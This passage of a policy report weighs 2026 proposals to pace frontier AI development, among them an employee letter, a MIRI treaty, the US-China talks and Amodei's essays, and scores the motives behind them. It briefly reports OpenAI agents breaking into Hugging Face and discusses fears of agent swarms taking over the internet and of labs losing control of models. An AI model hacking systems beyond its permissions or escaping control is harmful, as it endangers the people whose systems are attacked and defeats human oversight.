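| "Pacing the Frontier" | None specified | Tools still to be developed | An international effort, members unspecified | Not applicable yet |
| IFP | Possible shift of resources away from risky research; tighter chip controls on China | Technology still to be developed | Washington, with some joint US–China guidelines | No end stated for chip controls |
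| Lifland and colleagues | American companies first | Auditors inside the companies | Washington, then other countries if feasible | Depends on the option chosen |
| Scher and colleagues | Same ceilings for both countries | Mutual | The United States and China, others later | When superintelligence can be built safely |

The employees asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

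The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, as the blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so their employees probably needed little courage to sign it.

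The letter asks for an international effort to slow AI but doesn't name China. A club of American allies would satisfy its wording, so even someone who wanted only to contain China could sign it. Dario Amodei, whose September plan ends in global coordination but also calls for tighter chip controls, signed the letter. So did Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Signatories' answers to a more specific question, such as whether they would let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, would reveal more about their motives than their signatures do.

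IFP goes further on joint rules. It wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Seven of its 23 recommendations, though, would extend the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP sees the lead as a source of time and bargaining power, but none of its headline recommendations offers to relax a chip control in exchange for inspections.

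### A treaty that gives up the American lead

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligence built too soon would kill everyone. Their treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws and less than the team estimates DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI.

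To enforce this, the coalition would track the specialised chips that training requires. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (together costing about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The two governments could also check using their own intelligence agencies, so neither would have to rely on the other's assurances. Better algorithms can make an AI more capable without more computing power, so the treaty would also restrict some research.

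Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspections could leak secrets. The United States would keep its better existing models and more chips to run them on, but it could no longer increase its advantage by training larger ones. It is hard to see why anyone aiming for containment would propose these terms.

Rule-setting ambition is harder to rule out, because the treaty is much fairer to China than to everyone else. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and the coalition might impose economic sanctions on countries that stayed out. A French company could therefore face a limit that the French government had no part in choosing.

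No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. The text is good evidence of what some American safety researchers would give up, but it is not evidence of what the White House would concede.

### Starting with American companies

The AI Futures Project had earlier published a plan in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start at home. They give the US government four options:

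- Order a temporary pause in improving the most capable models. A company might have to spend all its computing power on serving customers, for example.
- Require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. On those figures, only 5% would remain for everything else.
- Let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
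- Set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge.

They would begin with the simplest option and use either the second or the third, but not both. They also want domestic limits to become international ones as early as possible.

Limits on American companies would at first give China a slower competitor without requiring anything in return. That sacrifice would look like stronger evidence of concern about risk if Lifland and colleagues didn't also argue that the limits would slow China, because Chinese laboratories would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

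A campaigner can therefore support domestic limits because they make American AI safer, while a China hawk can support the same limits because they deprive Chinese laboratories of something to copy. A Chinese reader who sees the second argument might reasonably wonder whether it is the real reason for the limits.

A numerical example suggests that it probably isn't. Suppose American models gain 10 points of capability a year. Chinese models gain 8, of which 3 come from Chinese research and 5 from copying. The American lead grows by 2 points a year. Now suppose domestic limits halve American progress to 5 points, and halve the gains from copying to 2.5. China still gains 5.5 points, so the American lead shrinks by half a point a year. (The numbers are invented.)

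In this example the limits slow China, but they slow the United States more. A China hawk could do better with chip controls or stronger security against theft, neither of which requires American companies to stop. The effect on China makes domestic limits easier to accept for someone who cares about the lead, but it doesn't make them that person's first choice. That could change if China copied nearly everything, so it matters how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

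The project has since worked on how a company could prove it was slowing down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company record what its chips do, publish the share of computing it uses to make AI more capable, and let an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the treaty from Scher's institute. The same records might eventually reassure Beijing, if it had some say in choosing the auditor.

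### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started talking, but they have gone much less far than any of these texts. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

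The channel is reasonably reciprocal, since either side can use it to warn the other. It also requires very little of either side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Both governments had already rejected a slowdown.

Each side then described what it wanted from the November round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" and expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a more detailed list. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the two countries define which risks count as major,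 then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one. It also wanted China to take a full part in the discussion. The two lists are compatible, and neither includes a limit on anyone's AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology.

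Bessent announced a firmer result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his statement that the leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would bind both countries equally, and it addresses one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. But this is Bessent's account, he described no way to verify compliance, and both armed forces probably intended to keep humans involved anyway. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

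It is less clear whether the AI dialogue met in November. A caption in Gilad Abiri's 24 November commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin still listed the next round as due that month. The results officials announced came from the leaders' meeting.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had announced its new restrictions on renting chips. China Daily had already accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. American advisers disagree about whether to negotiate AI cooperation and export controls together. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the dialogue and limiting it to exchanging technical practices. That would make the talks easier to sustain, but the US could then no longer offer looser export controls, the reward China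 most wants, in return for being careful.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

A country that is behind both rivals might find it easier to propose equal terms. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

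The choice of the G20 counts in the proposal's favour, because the United States and China are both members and would both take part in the drafting. Containing a rival would be an odd reason to choose it. Rule-setting ambition is a more plausible reason, and the proposal's name suggests that Burnham would like some of the credit.

But Britain would give up little, because the companies with the most capable models are American and Chinese. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A government could have good reasons for that order, but it means Britain is asking others to accept commitments before it has bound the developers it can regulate. The compact has no text yet, so it is unclear whether the independent checks would include foreign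 inspectors.

### When a refusal shows only distrust

The test assumes that the sponsor can verify the rival's side of the bargain. Suppose a sponsor worried about catastrophe would gain 100 if both sides obeyed a limit, but lose 300 if it obeyed and the rival cheated. It should agree only if it is more than 75% confident that the rival will comply. At 60% confidence it should refuse, as would a sponsor that wanted to dominate.

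If inspections raise that confidence to 90%, the exchange is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60, so the worried sponsor should accept. A sponsor who cared little about the danger might value the limit at only 20, so it would expect to lose 12 and would still refuse. These numbers are made up, but they show why a refusal becomes informative only once inspection is good enough.

Verification is not yet good enough for AI. Inspectors can count chips, but they also have to find out what the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition of research that makes AI more capable, and a company could hide forbidden work under another label. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how reluctant a company can be to let even a friendly outsider publish what it saw.

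A sponsor that blames its refusal on poor verification should therefore want better verification. IFP recommends prize competitions, government research programmes and a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify its use. These would cost a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on chips. If an official keeps saying that China can't be trusted but also opposes that research, distrust is a less convincing excuse for refusing.

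Two governments that might both want an agreement can also fail to reach one because they disagree about who should act first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government preferred the order that left it less exposed, and the talks failed. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty if the United States insisted on inspecting Chinese data centres before it relaxed chip controls and China insisted that the controls be relaxed first.

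Even good inspections cannot show what a country will do after it becomes much stronger. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. They suggest looking for "foreclosure guarantees," steps that would make the feared action difficult or impossible instead of merely discouraging it. A Chinese official may refuse a sincere American promise because no such guarantee comes with it.

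### Offers that nobody expects the rival to accept

If a government offers to accept a limit and its rival refuses, the government loses nothing. Suppose it would lose 500 units by accepting the limit, but thinks there is only a 2% chance that the rival will agree. Its expected loss from making the offer is then 10 units, and a little good publicity could be worth more than that.

A rival who suspects that an offer is a bluff can sometimes find out by accepting it. Ronald Reagan's critics suspected him of bluffing in 1981, when he offered to cancel the deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. The Soviets already had their missiles in place and refused. The offer turned out to be real, whatever some American officials had hoped in 1981. When Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a ban on the whole class of missiles six years later, Reagan signed the treaty that eliminated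 them.

An observer can look at how much work has gone into the offer. A serious sponsor proposes specific numbers, keeps the offer open when the rival asks for changes, and sends people who can negotiate the details. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts because a US–China meeting on AI in Geneva stalled in 2024.

China's offers deserve the same scrutiny. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, told Newsweek the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Xie did not say which Chinese models the brakes would apply to, or who would check. He also urged Americans to embrace open models, a market in which Chinese companies are especially strong. And a country that is behind has an obvious interest in joint limits if they would slow its rival more.

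Yuyuan Tantian suggests deadlines for reporting incidents, with consequences for missing them. This proposal is easier to take seriously because Chinese developers have accidents too. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing used the new channel to tell Washington before foreign researchers found out, that would be much better evidence of genuine concern than any ambassador's statement.

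## A worked assessment of the September 2026 proposal to slow AI

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. He published a sequel on 30 November. The essays make a good worked example because a wish to contain China would easily explain the request about chips but would hardly explain the request that AI companies slow down.

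### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

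He does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team the kind of access an employee has. The team checks the company's safety practices, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models.
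2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. They would need government support because some kinds of coordination raise legal problems.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

Amodei also wants to hold China back in the meantime. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". His other targets were chip smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres, distillation and the theft of model weights. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly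 over the next 3-5 years".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can be stricter, and thinks that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He backs three bills to tighten chip controls.

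Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei writes that it has taken other actions as "first steps" towards following the five principles voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time.

| Part of the proposal | Whom it would bind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own choice | Begun |
| Common limits and the five principles | All frontier companies in the United States, including Anthropic | No pacing law |
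| Chip, equipment and remote-access controls | American exporters on paper, but mostly Chinese developers in effect | Partly in force |
| Action against distillation and theft of weights | Chinese developers and anyone else who copies or steals models | Official advice on distillation, but no ban |
| Global coordination | American and Chinese developers | Talks, but no limits |

### Replies from Beijing

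The harshest official statement that reporters linked to Amodei's essay came from China's Commerce Ministry, which accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry made the remark on 9 September, three days before he published the essay, and Xinhua's report shows that it was answering American intelligence agencies' accusations about distillation. According to the longer Chinese report, the ministry also complained that Washington wants an outcome in which only America wins. Stan mistakenly reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof of the American pursuit of hegemony.

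The mistake matters because the ministry was judging an act of the US government, while in Stan's version it treats one executive's essay as state policy. The Global Times editorial of 13 September did treat the essay that way. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editors called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI and uphold Washington's hegemony. Washington had not adopted the plan, and Trump dismissed its main request within days. The Commerce Department did restrict remote access in November, as Amodei had asked, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed that rule for their own reasons.

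The Chinese text of the editorial summarises the plan as strangling China first to open a gap, and then negotiating a joint slowdown on conditions. This summary is hostile but gets the order of the steps fairly right. The editorial is less convincing when it lists protection against the theft of model weights as a measure to contain China, since a company that feared terrorists would guard its weights just as closely. The editors accept that AI could get out of control, and argue that excluding China would make this more likely. Their best-known phrase has a precedent outside China, as The Decoder, a Western technology site, had compared an earlier Amodei essay to a Cold War playbook in June.

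In Global Times' news report, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips. The two policies are in tension, but the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while CoCom restricted Western technology exports to it.

The Foreign Ministry was more restrained. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was even milder the next day, when he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not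 explicitly refuse a slowdown in either reply, though Rao understood Beijing to be dismissing the idea.

Between the two replies, on 14 September, Chinese authorities released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative precautions. China had published the first two versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so this one was almost certainly not an answer to Amodei. It is only modest evidence that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously, because a government gives up little by issuing recommendations.

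### Critics in America

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way. He also raises the share-sale objection, arguing that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

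Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government that can issue fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, sitting at the next desk and earning a fifth of that, would probably soon apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

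The objection is strong against a purely voluntary scheme, but Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and the sequel makes evaluators part of a proposed law. METR, the evaluator he names, has also shown some independence by disclosing Anthropic's redactions.

Karpf was writing before the sequel, which makes it harder to argue that everything in the plan helps Anthropic. A company seeking protection would want Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the broader claim that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. That seems too strong. Anthropic would lose customers if its agents attacked them, so the two must coincide at least sometimes.

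Other Americans looked mainly at the China measures and drew opposite conclusions. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees the same plan as a favour to Beijing. They disagree because each judges the whole package by one part of it, Shultz by the chip request and Leavy by the slowdown.

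The educator Stefan Bauschard (2026) found a problem in the reasoning that connects the two halves. He points out in *The Race to What?* that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, but assumes when he discusses China that these systems will be weapons under the control of whichever government builds them. Bauschard also asks what it means to "lead in AI", since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots or factories. Unless Amodei can specify which lead he means, nobody can tell how much of it he is prepared to give up.

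### Scoring the five parts

The calculation below compares two explanations, that Amodei mainly wants to contain China and that he mainly fears catastrophe. Each part gets a likelihood ratio, and a ratio above 1 favours containment. All the numbers are illustrative. The sympathetic reader tends to trust Amodei, and the sceptic tends to accept the containment explanation.

The test of who is behind a measure sets the starting point. Amodei wrote the plan, while Altman and Musk only applauded it. Amodei can put evaluators into Anthropic himself but needs governments for nearly everything else. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) dates Jacob Coxon's public warning to 8 September, four days before the essay. That timing is weak evidence of his motive, because either a worried executive or one protecting his company's reputation might have answered quickly. Both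 readers will start at 50%.

The assessment of embedded evaluators depends mostly on how much they burden the company. The sympathetic reader chooses 0.5, because letting outsiders watch how a company trains its models is intrusive and does nothing to slow China. The sceptic replies that Anthropic can end the arrangement and withhold evidence, and that it gains a reputation for openness, and so chooses 0.9.

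**Limits on American companies.** The most important test here is whom a measure binds. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, the slowdown would use up eight of those months, and the controls would set Chinese companies back by six. Amodei's package, which combines the two, would leave a 10-month lead. The controls alone would leave an 18-month lead, so someone who only wanted to hold China back would leave out the slowdown. For this reason, the sympathetic reader chooses 0.2.

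The sceptic doubts that the slowdown will happen. If it has only a 10% chance, the expected loss from asking for it is 0.8 months of lead, which is the figure the sceptic uses. That loss may be worth accepting to make the chip controls look like part of a safety plan. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the American lead.

For the measures against China, the question is whether the restriction fits the danger. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies are preventing. He adds that "even if they avoid those risks", they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. A Chinese laboratory could therefore meet every safety standard and still not get the chips. The sympathetic reader thinks the first reason would have been enough for someone who feared catastrophe, and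 chooses 1.5, the report's earlier figure for a rival-only measure. The sceptic chooses 3, because the second reason is about national power and meeting safety standards would not lift the restriction.

**Slowing down only as far as the lead allows.** When safety and the national lead conflict, Amodei is willing to use up the lead but not to fall behind. The sympathetic reader chooses 1, thinking that anyone who believed Chinese developers were careless would set the same limit. The sceptic chooses 1.5 because the limit puts the lead ahead of safety when the two conflict most.

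**Global coordination.** Amodei offers China talks and verification, but no common ceiling, no part in writing the first rules and no date for ending the chip controls. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. It proposes that Washington use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. Amodei, by contrast, wants restrictions now and does not say what would lift them. Still, someone determined to contain China had little need to mention a joint slowdown, so the sympathetic reader chooses 0.7. The sceptic considers the offer too vague to count and chooses 1.

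The last two columns repeat the exercise for commercial advantage, which is the charge that Karpf and several of the Chinese experts make.

| Part | Containment, sympathetic reader | Containment, sceptic | Commercial advantage, sympathetic reader | Commercial advantage, sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Limits on American companies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
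| Measures against China | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Slowdown no larger than the lead | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Global coordination | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied | 0.105 | 3.24 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Confidence, starting at 50% | 10% | 76% | 32% | 67% |

The figures for commercial advantage are closer together because the plan provides less evidence about that motive. Global Times quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University as saying that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open models and that Amodei wants the restrictions to protect its competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, adds that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. Amodei's positions on state law and lawsuits count against this motive, which is why the sympathetic reader goes as low as 0.5 for the limits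 on American companies. Each pair of columns compares one motive with risk concern, so the percentages for containment and commercial advantage should not be added.

Rule-setting ambition is harder to score. Under the plan, democracies would write the first standards and then approach China. Someone with that ambition would want this order, but someone in a hurry might also choose it, because the United States can reach an agreement with Britain faster than with China. A likelihood ratio near 1 seems fair.

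### The judgement that matters most

The two readers disagree most about the limits on American companies. If the sceptic accepted the sympathetic reader's 0.2 for that part and changed nothing else, the sceptic's confidence in containment would fall from 76% to 45%. Accepting only the sympathetic figure for the China measures would lower it to 62%, and accepting any other single figure would leave it at 64% or higher. The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether Amodei expects and wants American companies, including his own, to slow down.

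The starting point also has a large effect. An observer in Beijing who started at 80% would end at 30% using the sympathetic ratios and at 93% using the sceptic's.

Assessing the parts separately is more useful, because it shows that the two readers agree more than their totals suggest. On the evaluators and American limits alone, the sympathetic reader ends at 9% confidence in containment and the sceptic at 42%. On the China measures and the cap alone, they end at 60% and 82%. So both readers think the domestic half points away from containment and the China half points towards it. Amodei very likely has both motives. If he stopped fearing catastrophe, he would have little reason to propose a speed limit, but he would probably still want the chip controls.

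### Errors that distort the score

Anthropic's repeated appeals for tighter chip controls add very little evidence after the first, because a company that holds a belief would be expected to repeat it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools for making them the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* argued for tighter controls again in May, and *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported another such call in July. Amodei's September essay was at least the fourth appeal in 10 months. A sceptic who gave each one a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply them to 81 and become 99% confident in containment, but that would count much the same evidence four times.

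Sympathetic readers can also count the same idea twice. Embedded evaluators are the first step in the September proposal and the third principle in its November sequel, and the sequel's fifth principle largely restates the proposal's second step, so each idea gets one score here. The extra work behind the sequel deserves some weight, so a sceptic might now lower the 0.8 for American limits a little.

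Amodei's wish to restrict China and his refusal to fall behind it come from the same fear of a Chinese lead, so the cap's score in the table should reflect only what it adds for someone who already knows about the chip request. A sceptic who scored the cap in isolation might give it 3 instead of 1.5, which would raise the total to 6.48 and confidence in containment to 87%.

Critics also infer motives from effects. Chip controls would help Anthropic and hurt its Chinese competitors, but benefiting from a policy doesn't show why someone supports it. Amodei says he wants to slow China, but his reason remains uncertain, and the controls would have the same effect whether he fears an accident, an army or a competitor. Comparing the plan with the alternatives he could have chosen is more informative, as the difference between a 10-month and an 18-month lead shows.

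Another error is to assume that motives stay fixed. The Fudan analysts held it against Amodei that he did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In September he explained that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that worry him now. That explanation is convenient but plausible, since no 2023 model could have organised the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in June that transparency laws and chip controls had long felt like all that was possible, and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. Three months later he wanted to slow the whole industry. His views on China changed much less over the same period, so a score based on what he wrote in 2025 would be out of date for the half of the plan about slowing AI but still roughly right for the half about China.

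### Conduct that would change the score

The clearest evidence would come from a conflict inside Anthropic. Suppose the evaluators object to a finished model and the company holds it back for three months while OpenAI releases a competing one. If this is 10% likely under containment and 40% likely under risk concern, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the sceptic's confidence in containment should fall from 76% to 45%. If Anthropic instead replaced the evaluators after a critical report, that would support Karpf's view of who controls them.

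Anthropic's lobbying would also be revealing. The three chip bills already exist, while the five principles are still an outline. If Anthropic's lobbyists worked hard for the chip bills and let the pacing law fail, the sceptic would have been right that the slowdown was mostly for show. If this behaviour is four times as likely under containment as under risk concern, it should raise the sympathetic reader's confidence in containment from 10% to about 30%. The comparison should account for each bill's chances, since even a sincere lobbyist may put more effort into a bill that can pass.

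Congress could force the choice by considering a bill that limits American companies without tightening any chip control. A supporter of containment would oppose it. Amodei might oppose it too, for fear of losing the lead, but Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He should then accept at least a short slowdown without tighter chip controls.

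The China measures need a different kind of evidence. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if Washington paces its own companies, it must seriously pursue reciprocal Chinese restraint. Amodei could help by saying what restraint he would accept and which chips he would let China buy in return. If Chinese laboratories allowed inspections and he still opposed every chip sale, the ratio for those measures should rise well above the sceptic's 3.

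Beijing's conduct would also affect that ratio. Amodei's first reason for the restrictions is that Chinese laboratories run risks American companies avoid. That claim would be harder to sustain if Beijing made the precautions in Framework 3.0 compulsory and let outsiders check whether Chinese laboratories followed them, and he would be left mainly with the military argument. His first reason would look much stronger if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful model and hid the incident.
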